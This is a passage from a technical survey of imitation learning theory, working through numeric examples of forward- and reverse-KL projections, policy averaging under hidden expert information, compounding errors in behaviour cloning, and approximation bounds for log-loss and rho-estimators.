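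For long text, the entropy term can make the bound useless. A response of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives $H\log|A|\approx5{,}400$, so even $\tau=0.01$ allows a gap of 54. If the task gives a single reward between −1 and 1 at the end, the gap can never exceed 2. A good reference policy $\pi_0$ makes the bound much tighter, because the same derivation then replaces $H\log|A|$ with the forward KL from the expert's trajectories to those of $\pi_0$. If behaviour cloning has produced a reference within a KL of 5 over the whole response, $\tau=0.01$ adds at most 0.05 to the gap.

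Lowering the penalties to remove the bias requires more data. Zhou and colleagues require a number of practice episodes that grows in proportion to $1/(\tau\varepsilon)$, and both that number and the number of demonstrations contain a term that grows as $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$. To guarantee an ordinary gap of $g$ this way, a designer has to shrink $\tau$, $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ in proportion to $g$, so the requirements grow as $1/g^2$. Halving $g$ therefore takes about four times as many demonstrations and practice episodes, whereas halving the regularised gap at fixed penalty strengths takes about twice as many.

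## Derivations: the policy selected from a class that lacks the expert

When the policy class does not contain the expert, the ranking of its policies depends on the distance used to compare them with the expert, even with no regulariser, unlimited demonstrations and a perfect search. The policy closest to the expert under a given distance is the *projection* of the expert onto the class.

### One steering distribution for two routes

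An expert steers around an obstacle. In half the episodes its steering value comes from a normal distribution centred on −1 (left), and in the other half from one centred on +1 (right), both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A steering value between −0.5 and 0.5 causes a collision, which happens to the expert about three times in ten million episodes. The learner can use only one normal distribution, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$.

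If the learner outputs a single number $m$ and trains on squared error, its average loss is $m^2+1.01$. This is smallest at $m=0$, which steers straight at the obstacle. Absolute error does not solve the problem. Moving $m$ to the right brings it closer to half the demonstrations and farther from the other half by the same amount, so every value well inside the gap has the same average error of 1.

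Forward KL equals, up to a constant,

$$\log s+\frac{1.01+m^2}{2s^2}.$$

The minimum is at $m=0$ and $s^2=1.01$, the mean and variance of the expert's steering. About 38% of this learner's actions hit the obstacle. Only 19% fall within 0.2 of either route's centre, compared with 95% of the expert's. If $s$ is fixed at 0.1, the best mean is still 0, so the learner hits the obstacle almost every time. This is the racing-driver case that Ke and colleagues describe.

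Reverse KL selects a narrow distribution on one side, with a mean very close to 1 or −1 and a standard deviation very close to 0.1. Wherever this learner acts, its probability density is twice the expert's, so the divergence is $\log 2\approx0.69$ on either side. If the expert went right 60% of the time, the divergence would be 0.51 on the right and 0.92 on the left, but a gradient search that started on the left could stay there, since every small step towards the centre increases the loss.

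The table compares the two candidates under four distances. Jensen–Shannon here is half the sum that Ho and Ermon use.

| Distance from the expert | Wide: mean 0, variance 1.01 | Narrow: mean 1, standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.61 | 99.3 |
| Reverse KL | 18.2 | 0.69 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Total variation | 0.76 | 0.50 |

With a reward of 1 for avoiding the obstacle, the wide learner earns 0.62 and the narrow one earns almost exactly 1, like the expert. As with the tree, the narrow learner does worse than the wide one if only the route it ignores is rewarded, earning nothing while the wide learner earns 0.31. A learner that could mix two normal distributions would match the expert under all four distances.

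### Missing behaviour and invented behaviour

All four distances in the table are *f-divergences*, which have the form

$$D_f(P_E,P_\pi)=\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,f\!\left(\frac{P_E(\tau)}{P_\pi(\tau)}\right)$$

for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. Two limits of $f$ explain most of the differences in the table. Behaviour that the learner invents, and the expert never shows, adds $f(0)$ per unit of the learner's probability. Behaviour of the expert's that the learner omits adds the limit of $f(u)/u$ as $u$ grows, per unit of the expert's probability.

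Forward KL has $f(u)=u\log u$, so it penalises omissions infinitely and inventions only indirectly, because they use up probability that the learner could have assigned to the expert's behaviour. This produces *mode covering*, in which the learner spreads over all the peaks, or modes, of the expert's distribution and over whatever lies between them. Reverse KL has $f(u)=-\log u$, which swaps the two penalties and produces *mode concentration*, often called mode seeking. Total variation penalises each kind of error by ½, and Jensen–Shannon by about 0.35, so their projections depend more on the details of the class.

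In a small example from Ke and colleagues, the expert chooses actions $a$ and $b$ with equal probability and never chooses $c$. The learner can always take $a$, always take $b$, or follow a mixed policy that takes each of them with probability $\varepsilon$ and $c$ otherwise. Forward KL selects the mixed policy for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, even if that policy takes $c$ 98% of the time. Reverse KL selects a policy that always takes $a$ or always takes $b$, unless the mixed policy never takes $c$. A short calculation shows that Jensen–Shannon switches to the mixed policy at $\varepsilon=0.25$, so the learner may take $c$ in up to half of its episodes. Ke and colleagues also enumerated every policy in a three-by-three grid world with an undesirable centre square, and again only reverse KL selected a policy that kept to one of the expert's routes.

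This is why Ke and colleagues recommend reverse KL when one good way of doing a task is enough. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, classified imitation methods similarly, using occupancy measures. They showed that AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) minimises reverse KL. Its reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the classifier's output, and for the best classifier this equals $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$. The average of that reward over the learner's own behaviour is minus the reverse KL. They also changed the reward to create a forward-KL version, FAIRL.

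Ghasemipour and colleagues suspected that adversarial methods outperform cloning because they concentrate on modes and because they match how often the expert visits each state. In their simulated control experiments, matching state visits explained most of the advantage. The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the policy class is too small to contain the expert's behaviour, as in the obstacle example.

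Reverse KL is also harder to measure. Recordings of the expert provide the average that forward KL needs, but not the expert's probability for an action that only the learner takes. Ke and colleagues warn that estimating it with a classifier may need exponentially many samples. A language model used as the expert can provide those probabilities directly. In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) prove how much data is needed to train with them.

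### Information that only the expert has

A class can also lack the expert because the learner sees less. Let both see an observation $o$, and let the expert also see hidden information $c$. The expert follows $\pi_E(a\mid o,c)$ and the learner $\pi(a\mid o)$. Write $\bar\pi(a\mid o)=\mathbb{E}_{c\mid o}[\pi_E(a\mid o,c)]$ for the expert's action probabilities averaged over what the learner cannot see. Multiplying and dividing by $\bar\pi$ inside the logarithm splits the forward-KL loss in two:

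$$\mathbb{E}_{c\mid o}\big[KL(\pi_E\|\pi)\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c\mid o}\big[KL(\pi_E\|\bar\pi)\big]}_{I(A;C\mid o)}+KL(\bar\pi\|\pi).$$

The learner affects only the last term, which is zero at $\pi=\bar\pi$. The remainder is the conditional *mutual information* between the expert's action $A$ and the hidden information $C$, which measures how much knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $A$.

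Suppose one of two doors gives a reward of +1 and the other gives −2, with each equally likely to be the good one, while a third, safe option gives 0. The expert knows which door is good and always opens it. The learner lacks this information, so it matches the expert's average behaviour, which is to open each door half the time and never take the safe option. The remaining loss is $\log 2$, which more training cannot reduce.

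Weihs, Jain and colleagues proved in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) that imitation selects this average, an effect they called "policy averaging". Three papers from 2026 derive the leftover term for language models: *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni), *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen) and *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues). The setting is on-policy self-distillation, in which the expert and learner are versions of the same model, but the expert also sees a reference solution. Hossain and colleagues add that the averaged policy is at least as random as the expert is on average. The increase in entropy is exactly the mutual information, so in the door example a completely predictable expert produces a learner with an entropy of $\log 2$.

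It is less clear whether a reference solution counts as hidden. Yang and colleagues say that no increase in the learner's capacity removes the leftover term, because a question has several valid solutions and the learner cannot know which one the expert has read. Hossain and colleagues note that each problem in their data has one fixed reference, so a capable enough learner could infer something about it from the problem. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different parts of the solution. The problem determines the final answer, so a learner that fails to predict it lacks capacity, but perhaps no learner can predict which valid route or wording the reference uses.

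The average $\bar\pi$ is still the right target when the learner is restricted in other ways. Feng and colleagues prove that, for any policy class, training on the separate hidden cases ranks the policies exactly as training on $\bar\pi$ would. In the obstacle example, suppose the expert follows a sign that the learner cannot see, rather than choosing its side at random. Averaging over the sign gives the same two-peaked distribution as before, so forward KL selects the same wide distribution. The loss is now $0.69+1.61=2.30$, of which 0.69 comes from the hidden sign and 1.61 from having only one peak.

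When the learner makes a sequence of choices, the expert's average advice depends on whose behaviour determines the states it is averaged over. Weihs and colleagues describe a corridor with a goal at one end. The learner starts in the middle, does not know which end has the goal, and sees only a short distance. If the training states come from a random walk, the expert's advice averages to left or right with equal probability until an end comes into view. With ends 10 steps away and a view of 1 step, a learner that follows this advice takes 91 steps on average. The best policy available to the learner walks towards one end and turns back if the goal is not there, which takes 19 steps on average. The expert takes 10.

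Cloning the expert's own recordings gives a different result if the learner remembers its moves. In the recordings, an expert that has stepped right always has its goal on the right, so the clone learns to continue in the direction of its first step. But it chooses that step at random, without any information about the goal. Half the time it reaches the goal in 10 steps. In the other half, it arrives at an empty end, a situation that never occurs in the recordings.

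### Reverse KL and the geometric mean

For one observation, expanding the reverse-KL loss gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\mid o}\big[KL(\pi\|\pi_E)\big]=KL(\pi\|\pi_{geo})-\log Z,\qquad \pi_{geo}(a\mid o)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{c\mid o}\big[\log\pi_E(a\mid o,c)\big]\Big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The learner's target is therefore a normalised geometric mean, as it was with a reference policy, but now taken over the hidden cases. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Flux-OPD*, derive this for language models and call $-\log Z$ the conflict term, because it grows as the expert's distributions for different hidden cases overlap less. Both averages have an older use in combining forecasts, where *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* derives them from the two directions of KL. Ortega (2024), in *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections*, interprets the arithmetic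 mean as "or" and the geometric mean as "and". An action keeps a high probability in the geometric mean only if it is acceptable in every hidden case.

This can help in the door example if the expert is not deterministic. Suppose the expert opens the good door 90% of the time, takes the safe option 9.9% of the time, and opens the bad door 0.1% of the time. A learner that follows the arithmetic mean still takes the safe option only 9.9% of the time and earns about −0.45. In the geometric mean, each door has weight $\sqrt{0.9\times0.001}=0.03$ and the safe option has weight 0.099. After normalisation, a learner that follows the geometric mean takes the safe option 62% of the time and earns −0.19.

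That result depends on very small probabilities. If the expert opened the bad door once in a million times instead of once in a thousand, and took the safe option correspondingly more often, the learner would take the safe option 98% of the time. The arithmetic mean would hardly change. So under reverse KL, two experts that look identical in any realistic set of recordings can lead to very different learners.

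The method fails with the original expert, which always opens the good door. Every action has probability zero in at least one hidden case, so $Z=0$ and the loss is infinite for every policy. Wang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every token has positive probability in every context. For a finite loss, it is enough that at least one action has positive probability in every hidden case.

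Hidden information can reverse the advantage that reverse KL had at the obstacle, where it kept the learner on one side when the expert chose its side at random. Suppose again that a sign the learner can't see determines the side, and that training scores the learner's steering against the expert's distribution for the sign actually present. Minimising reverse KL then gives the learner the geometric mean of the expert's two distributions. If these are normal distributions centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, their geometric mean is a normal distribution centred on 0 with the same standard deviation. The learner therefore steers into the obstacle almost every time.

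The expert's steering, seen without the sign, is the same in both cases. But always going right now has a loss of 0 when the sign points right and 200 when it points left, for an average of 100. Steering at the obstacle has a loss of 50 either way. Scoring against the averaged expert $\bar\pi$ would restore the one-sided solution, so calling reverse KL "mode seeking" is safe only when one also says whether the score depends on hidden information. Forward KL gives the same answer with either score.

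The conflict term can also affect behaviour over a whole episode. Wang and colleagues treat the text so far as fixed, as token-level training usually does, which leaves the term with no direct influence on the learner. But a learner that minimises reverse KL over complete episodes can avoid situations where the conflict is large. Suppose the expert chooses evenly between two roads, one leading to the doors with the 90% expert and the other to a place where hidden information does not matter. The first road carries a later loss of $-\log 0.159\approx1.84$, so the episode-level optimum takes the second road 86% of the time, compared with 50% under token-level training.

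### The closest policy and the best policy

With the deterministic expert, guessing between the doors earns $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(-2)=-0.5$ on average. The expert earns 1, and the best policy available to the learner takes the safe option and earns 0. Guessing is closer to the expert in total variation (0.5, compared with 1 for the safe policy) because it matches the expert's action half the time and the safe policy never does. But guessing has the larger imitation gap, 1.5 compared with 1.

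This is consistent with the total variation bound on the gap. Rewards span a range of 3, so a total variation of 0.5 allows a gap of up to 1.5, which equals the guesser's actual gap. For the safe policy, the bound allows a gap of 3, but the actual gap is much smaller. If the reward for a wrong door were $-b$ instead of $-2$, guessing would have an expected reward of $(1-b)/2$ and would beat the safe option whenever $b$ was below 1, but the imitator guesses regardless of $b$.

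The example simplifies one that Weihs and colleagues call Poisoned Doors. One door always gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the agent must find by trial and error. One of the other doors gives 2 and the rest give −2, and only the expert knows which door gives 2. With four doors in all, the expert gets 2, the best policy without the expert's knowledge gets 1 by entering the code, and the imitator gets −0.67 on average.

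Two variants in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) show that the problem doesn't depend on large penalties. In the first, one of two doors gives a reward of 1, and the agent can listen to find out which, at a penalty of 0.1. The best learner listens first and gets 0.9, but the expert never needs to listen, so the imitator guesses and gets 0.5 on average. In the second, the agent can't listen, and opening the good door gives 2 if it is the left one and 1 if it is the right. Always opening the left door gives 1 on average, while imitation gives 0.75. Imitation averages the expert's actions over the hidden cases, so it can never introduce an action that the expert takes in none of them. This rules out most ways of gathering information that the expert already has.

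Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a post by Paul Christiano, makes the same point about a learner that lacks skill instead of information. A person stacks blocks successfully in 3 seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them but can knock them over in almost the same way as the person. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The person wants the robot to stack the blocks, even slowly, but none of the demonstrations show slow stacking.

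The post gives no calculation, but the claim is easy to check if we treat the robot's failures as identical to the person's. Hellinger distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence both select a policy that always fails. So does reverse KL, because it is infinite for any policy that sometimes succeeds slowly. Total variation is 0.95 whether the robot always fails or fails only 5% of the time, so it favours neither policy. Forward KL is infinite for every policy, because the robot can never reproduce the fast success.

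Christiano had considered imitation as a safety measure, since a copy of its user would never do anything the user would not do. The robot undermines that guarantee, because its actions depend on how training approximates behaviour it cannot reproduce. As a fallback, he suggests maximising either the quality of the outcome or a rater's score for how well an action achieves what the user intended. But he says maximisation has its own problems, so he still thought direct imitation was worth trying to fix.

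### Repair by training on reward

Further training on the task's reward can move a learner from the policy closest to the expert to the one in its class that earns the most reward. Weihs and colleagues cite policy averaging as an explanation for the common observation that reinforcement learning after imitation improves an agent. In the door example, a learner trained on reward soon finds that guessing loses money on average, and if it tries the safe option, it finds that this earns more.

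But the learner has to try the safe option to learn to choose it. A policy-gradient method changes an action's score in proportion to the action's current probability, and perfect imitation has reduced the safe option's probability to zero. If imitation leaves that probability at 0.0001, the learner tries the safe option about once in 10,000 attempts. Poisoned Doors is much harder, because a random guess at a ten-digit code has a one in ten billion chance of being right. Weihs and colleagues conclude that starting from imitation in Poisoned Doors is strictly worse than starting from nothing, since the agent must first unlearn its preference for the other doors.

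Their method, ADVISOR, therefore mixes the two kinds of training from the start:

$$w(s)\cdot L_{imitation}+(1-w(s))\cdot L_{reward}.$$

The weight $w(s)$ depends on how closely an auxiliary policy, trained only to imitate the expert from the learner's observations, matches the expert. Where the match is close, imitation gets most of the weight. In the door example the auxiliary policy can only guess, so the weight shifts towards reward. This comparison works best when the designer has the expert's action probabilities. If only the expert's chosen actions are available, an expert that tosses a coin looks the same as one that follows a sign hidden from the learner.

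Yang and colleagues instead use reward to decide whether each token in an answer becomes more or less likely, and use the informed expert only to decide by how much. They do this partly because the mutual-information term disturbs training on individual examples, even though its average effect on the gradient is zero.

Other repairs change the expert. Feng and colleagues prove that an expert can succeed every time and still teach the learner nothing. Suppose the task is to write ten binary digits that are all equal, and the learner writes random digits, succeeding on average once in 512 attempts. An expert that can read the learner's last digit in advance recommends that digit at every position, so following its advice always succeeds. But the learner doesn't know its last digit in advance, and the recommendations average to equal probabilities of 0 and 1, so a learner that imitates them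 keeps writing random digits.

The paper also proves a result that does carry over. For a small change in the learner's policy, the benefit depends on how much better the expert's recommended actions are on average when the learner follows its usual policy afterwards. In the door example, opening either door is worth −0.5 to a learner that cannot tell them apart, so the expert's advice is harmful on average to a learner that already takes the safe option.

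The problem does not arise if the learner can imitate the expert. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, show that it is sufficient for the expert's action, given the learner's observation, not to depend on anything else the expert sees. RAIL trains the expert by reinforcement learning on a representation limited to what both can observe. Li and colleagues train the expert and learner together and pull the expert back towards the learner in each round. They prove that, with exact updates, the learner changes as it would under a standard form of reinforcement learning within its own policy class, even though it trains only by imitation.

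All these methods need a reward at some stage, and designers often turn to imitation because they don't have one. A human driver's habits are also hard to retrain. But a designer can sometimes record demonstrations with the expert under the same limits as the learner, for example by having the driver steer remotely from the car's own camera feed. In the door example, an expert who could not see behind the doors would take the safe option, and plain behaviour cloning would copy it.

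## Worst-case bounds for learning from recorded demonstrations

A designer can know which policy a learner selects from a restricted class without knowing how badly that policy can perform over a long episode. The risk of poor performance is greatest when the learner has only recordings, because it has no data on what happens after its own mistakes.

### How errors compound

Suppose the expert is deterministic and every step earns a reward between 0 and 1. On states from the expert's recordings, the learner picks a different action in a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps. Until its first mistake, the learner's episode is identical to the expert's. The chance of a mistake somewhere in $H$ steps is at most $H\epsilon$, and a mistake can lose at most the whole episode's reward, $H$. Therefore

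$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le H^2\epsilon.$$

This is the classical bound for behaviour cloning, from Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Foster and colleagues note that Ross and Bagnell also found a three-state task where the loss grows this fast.

For example, suppose a car earns 1 for every step on a narrow road and nothing after leaving it, with $H=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the learner earns about 95.1 and the expert earns 100, a gap of 4.9. If all the mistakes happen at the first step, the learner leaves the road immediately in 10% of episodes and the gap is 10, exactly $H^2\epsilon$. If the car can return to the road at once, each mistake loses only one step's reward and the gap is 0.1.

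How bad things get therefore depends on the task as well as on the error rate. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes, assuming unlimited data:

- Easy: the policy class contains the expert. Training can drive $\epsilon$ to zero, so there is nothing to compound.
- Goldilocks: the class lacks the expert, but the expert visits every state the learner visits, at least $1/C$ times as often.
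- Hard: the class lacks the expert, and the learner can reach states the expert never visits. The recordings then contain no advice on how to recover, and growth of order $H^2\epsilon$ is unavoidable without further access to the expert.

In the Goldilocks regime, the learner's error rate on its own states is at most $C\epsilon$. If one wrong action loses at most $u$ when the expert takes over afterwards, the gap is at most $\min(HCu\epsilon,\,H^2\epsilon)$. For the car that recovers at once, $u=1$. The bound then falls from 10 to 1 if the expert strays often enough to make $C=10$, but it is no better than the classical one if the expert strays so rarely that $C$ exceeds 100. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real tasks belong to this regime.

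Spencer and colleagues also dispute a popular explanation for failures such as a car that keeps braking because it braked a moment ago. In 2019, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine attributed these failures to the learner mistaking the causes of the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues reply that plain cloning recovers the expert if the learner sees everything the expert used and has unlimited recordings covering every situation. On that view, the failures come from too little data or from a policy class that doesn't contain the expert's policy.

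### What happens when the class contains the expert

The classical bound starts from an error rate per step and multiplies it by $H$ to get the chance of an error per episode. Foster and colleagues avoid that multiplication by working with whole episodes from the start. They consider the probability that learner and expert disagree at least once in an episode, which is the same whichever of them is acting because the two episodes coincide until the first disagreement. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's therefore adds no penalty, whereas in the classical argument it adds a factor of $H$.

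Training on log-probabilities controls this episode-level disagreement directly. For a deterministic expert inside a finite class, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward in an episode and $N$ the number of demonstrations. The horizon does not appear. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the gap is at most 0.014, whether an episode lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

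The bound can still depend on the horizon $H$ through $R$ or through the size of the policy class. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R=H$ and the bound grows in proportion to $H$ rather than $H^2$. If the learner uses a separate policy for each step, each chosen from a million options, the class contains $(10^6)^H$ policies. For $H=100$, the same calculation gives a bound of 1.1, which guarantees nothing when the total reward cannot exceed 1. Most neural networks avoid this because they use the same weights at every step.

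An expert that chooses its actions randomly is harder to copy. The leading term of the bound becomes proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/N}$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices make its return vary. Since $\sigma$ is at most $R$, the gap as a fraction of $R$ still does not depend explicitly on the horizon. However, halving the gap can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

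Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with learners that had the same network architecture as their experts, so that the class contained the expert. They scaled rewards so that longer episodes were not worth more. For a simulated walking robot, the gap between learner and expert did not grow between horizons of 50 and 500 steps, and in the Atari game Beamrider it shrank slightly as episodes got longer. The gap did grow in a language task, where a small transformer had to close between 10 and 40 brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the expert's complexity. The weights of the expert network grew with the length of the task, which suggests that longer bracket sequences need a larger policy class.

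A long horizon alone therefore does not make errors compound when the policy class contains the expert and the actions are discrete. Misspecification is a plausible cause. If even the best policy in the class makes mistakes at rate $\epsilon$ per step, the guarantee that Foster and colleagues give for cloning that simply counts errors contains the term $RH\epsilon$, which grows with the horizon $H$. They can remove this dependence on the horizon by measuring misspecification with the chi-squared divergence, but that divergence can be infinite for a policy that is very close to the expert in Hellinger distance.

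### A case where log-loss selects the wrong policy

Rohatgi and colleagues ask how close a learner can get to the best its class allows. Let $\Delta$ be the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's trajectories and those of the closest policy in the class. They look for guarantees of the form

$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi},P_E)\ \le\ C_{apx}\cdot\Delta+\text{a term that vanishes as } N \text{ grows}.$$

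This kind of guarantee is called *agnostic* because it holds whether or not the policy class contains the expert. With unlimited data, the imitation gap is at most $R\sqrt{C_{apx}\Delta}$, or $4R\,C_{apx}\Delta$ if the expert is deterministic, where $C_{apx}$ is the approximation factor.

A version of one of their examples, with round numbers, shows how the factor can grow with the horizon. A language model writes responses of $H$ tokens, each 0 or 1. One rare prompt makes up 1 in 10,000 episodes, and the expert answers it with all ones. It answers every other prompt with all zeros, including a common prompt that makes up a fifth of episodes. The class contains only two policies:

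- Policy A copies the expert except on the rare prompt, where it gives each correct token a probability of only 0.1.
- Policy B copies the expert except on the common prompt, where its first token is wrong 20% of the time.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that differ from the expert's | 0.01% | 4% |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the expert | 0.0002 | 0.042 |
| Average log-loss per response, $H=100$ | 0.023 | 0.045 |
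| Average log-loss per response, $H=1{,}000$ | 0.230 | 0.045 |

Policy A is better at either length because it goes wrong 400 times less often. Log-loss selects Policy A at 100 tokens but Policy B above about 194 tokens, and more demonstrations only make the choice of Policy B more certain. This happens because log-loss penalises Policy A for every wrong token in its answer to the rare prompt, although the first wrong token already makes the response wrong. At 1,000 tokens, the selected policy's squared distance from the expert is about 210 times the smallest available.

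In general, Rohatgi and colleagues show that log-loss cloning can end up at a squared distance of order $\min(1, H\Delta)$. Leaving constants aside, a class within 0.0001 of the expert could produce a learner at a squared distance of 0.1 after 1,000 tokens and 1 after 10,000. The factor has no upper limit if a policy can give zero probability to something the expert does. If Policy A never wrote a 1, its log-loss would be infinite and the learner would choose Policy B at every length.

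### How bad log-loss cloning can get

To rule out infinite losses, Rohatgi and colleagues assume that the expert's probability for an action is never more than $W$ times the probability that any policy in the class gives it. In the example, $W=10$. They then prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi},P_E)\ \lesssim\ \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)+\log W\,\log(1/\delta)}{N}+\frac{H\log W}{\delta}\cdot\Delta.$$

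The factor $H$ reflects the double counting in the example. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over whole responses is at most 2, but the distances at $H$ separate steps can add up to $2H$. An argument that ignored the step-by-step structure would give a much larger factor, $W^H$, but the bound is still weak. With $H=1{,}000$ and $W=10$, $H\log W$ is about 2,300, which turns the example's $\Delta$ of 0.0002 into 0.46 even before dividing by $\delta$.

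The $1/\delta$ comes from unlucky datasets. A prompt that occurs once in 10,000 episodes appears in about 1% of datasets with 100 episodes. In those datasets it makes up at least 1% of the data, a hundred times its true frequency, and minimising log-loss can then rule out a good policy because of it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that plain log-loss cloning can't avoid this without far more data. They instead split the demonstrations into several parts, train a separate policy on each part in one half, and use the other half to choose among these policies with a more robust test. This removes the $1/\delta$ with little extra computation, but the factor $H\log W$ remains.

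### Limiting the influence of one trajectory

The robust test is the *$\rho$-estimator*, a method from statistics developed by Baraud, Birgé and Sart. It compares policies in pairs, using the ratio $x$ between the probabilities they give to a whole recorded trajectory. The environment's own probabilities cancel in this ratio, so the learner doesn't need to know them. Instead of the logarithm, the estimator uses

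$$g(x)=\frac{1-\sqrt{x}}{1+\sqrt{x}},$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. It adds up $g$ over the demonstrations and selects the policy whose worst total against any rival is smallest.

In the two-policy example, a response to the rare prompt counts almost 1 against Policy A, whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000. This adds 0.0001 to the average over all episodes. On the common prompt, Policy A gives the expert's response a probability of 1 and Policy B gives it 0.8, so $g(1.25)\approx-0.056$ counts in favour of Policy A. A fifth of that is about −0.011, which outweighs the 0.0001, so the $\rho$-estimator selects Policy A whatever the response length.

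Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if this estimator searches the full class, it has an approximation factor of 68, which doesn't depend on $H$ or $W$. The recordings therefore contain enough information to prevent error from growing with the horizon. But squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2, so this guarantee is informative only when $\Delta$ is below about 0.03. The estimator is also hard to run on a large class, because it must search for a policy and its strongest rival together, using products of $H$ probability ratios.

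Rohatgi and colleagues prove a limit on any procedure that chooses the policy for each step in turn, using only the expert's exact policy up to that step and its own earlier choices. Such a procedure must commit to its early steps before it can use what the expert does later. For some tasks, its approximation factor is at least of order $H$, even with unlimited data. If each step has its own separate policy, the limit applies to the ordinary training loss and to any replacement that also adds up over single steps.

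In the construction that proves this limit, the closest policy is at a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$ from the expert. For $H=100$ that is about $10^{-30}$, and a hundred times as much is still negligible. The theorem therefore rules out a better general guarantee for losses of this kind, but it doesn't show that these losses must do noticeable harm. Rohatgi and colleagues call whether a stronger construction exists an interesting open question. The theorem also doesn't directly cover networks that share weights across steps. The evidence of practical harm is the failure of log-loss itself, as in the two-policy example, where the better policy differs from the expert by a realistic amount.

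When the expert is another model, the learner can use the expert's probabilities as well as its actions. Rohatgi and colleagues propose replacing each term of the log-loss with

$$\log\big((1-\lambda)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\,\pi_E(a\mid s)\big),\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{H^2N}.$$

This *smoothing* prevents infinite losses. With 1,000 tokens and 10,000 demonstrations, $\lambda$ is $10^{-10}$, so a token that the expert gives probability 1 can add at most 23 to the loss. The approximation factor no longer depends on $W$, but it still grows linearly in $H$, up to a logarithmic factor. Smoothing changes almost nothing in the two-policy example, because Policy A's probabilities of 0.1 are far above $\lambda$.

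Mixing at the level of the whole response works better. If the learner maximises the logarithm of $P_\pi+P_E$ for each recorded trajectory, no trajectory can add more than $\log 2$ to the learner's loss. In the example, Policy A's average loss is then 0.00007 at any length and Policy B's is 0.021. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this method also has a constant approximation factor. It is simpler than the $\rho$-estimator because it doesn't search over rival policies, but nobody has shown how to optimise it efficiently for large policy classes.

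Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for reverse KL. Suppose the expert supplies its full probabilities at every recorded state. The obvious method sums the learner's reverse KL along each of the expert's trajectories and averages the totals. But the expert may visit states that a given learner would never reach. If a driver uses two routes and a learner always takes the left one, this method penalises the learner for what it would do on the right one. When the reverse KL along any trajectory totals at most $B$, the approximation factor can be about $B^2$. Capping each trajectory's loss at 1 reduces the factor to order $B$, the smallest possible for any method that learns at the best rate. For $B=100$, this reduces the factor from about 10,000 to about 100, up to constants and logarithms. $B$ can itself grow with the horizon, so the guarantee can still depend on length even though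 $H$ doesn't appear in the formula.

### The computational obstacle

The recordings contain enough information, but an efficient algorithm may not be able to use it. Rohatgi and colleagues study this for autoregressive linear models, which choose each token from a weighted sum of fixed features, much like the last layer of a language model. Ordinary log-loss training is efficient for these models, but its approximation factor is of order $H$. The researchers prove that, under a cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, or even to order $\log H$.

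This assumption is the *sub-exponential decisional learning parity with noise* hypothesis. Someone secretly picks a subset of $n$ bit positions, then publishes many random $n$-bit strings. Each string is labelled by whether its bits at those positions add up to an odd number, but some labels are wrong. The hypothesis is that no algorithm can distinguish these labels from coin tosses, even with far more than polynomial time.

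The proof of the hardness result relies on the assumption that no fast enough algorithm exists for noisy parities. Rohatgi and colleagues call this assumption plausible, but nobody has proved it.

The hardness result doesn't exclude a factor of $\sqrt H$, and it doesn't apply when the learner has access to the expert's probabilities. For models with two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns blocks of $K$ tokens at a time and has a factor of order $H/K$. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed $K$, but the data and computation it needs grow very quickly with $K$.

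### The same training under forward KL

Liu and colleagues report that *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) proves a constant approximation factor for the same method, ordinary log-loss training, when forward KL measures the distance. This looks much more favourable than the factor of order $H$, but the two results are compatible because log-loss training with unlimited data minimises forward KL. In the two-policy example at 1,000 tokens, forward KL is 0.230 for Policy A and 0.045 for Policy B, so the learner chooses the closest policy by this measure. However, forward KL ranks the two policies in the opposite order from their rate of wrong responses.

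The amount of data needed also grows with the horizon. If the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's and the learner's probabilities is at most $G$ at each step, the finite-data error is of order $HG\log|\Pi|/N$. With a horizon of 1,000 tokens, $G=\log 10$ and a million policies, it takes about 32,000 demonstrations to bring this down to 1. Every policy in the class must also give some probability to everything the expert does, which a small model may be unable to do well.

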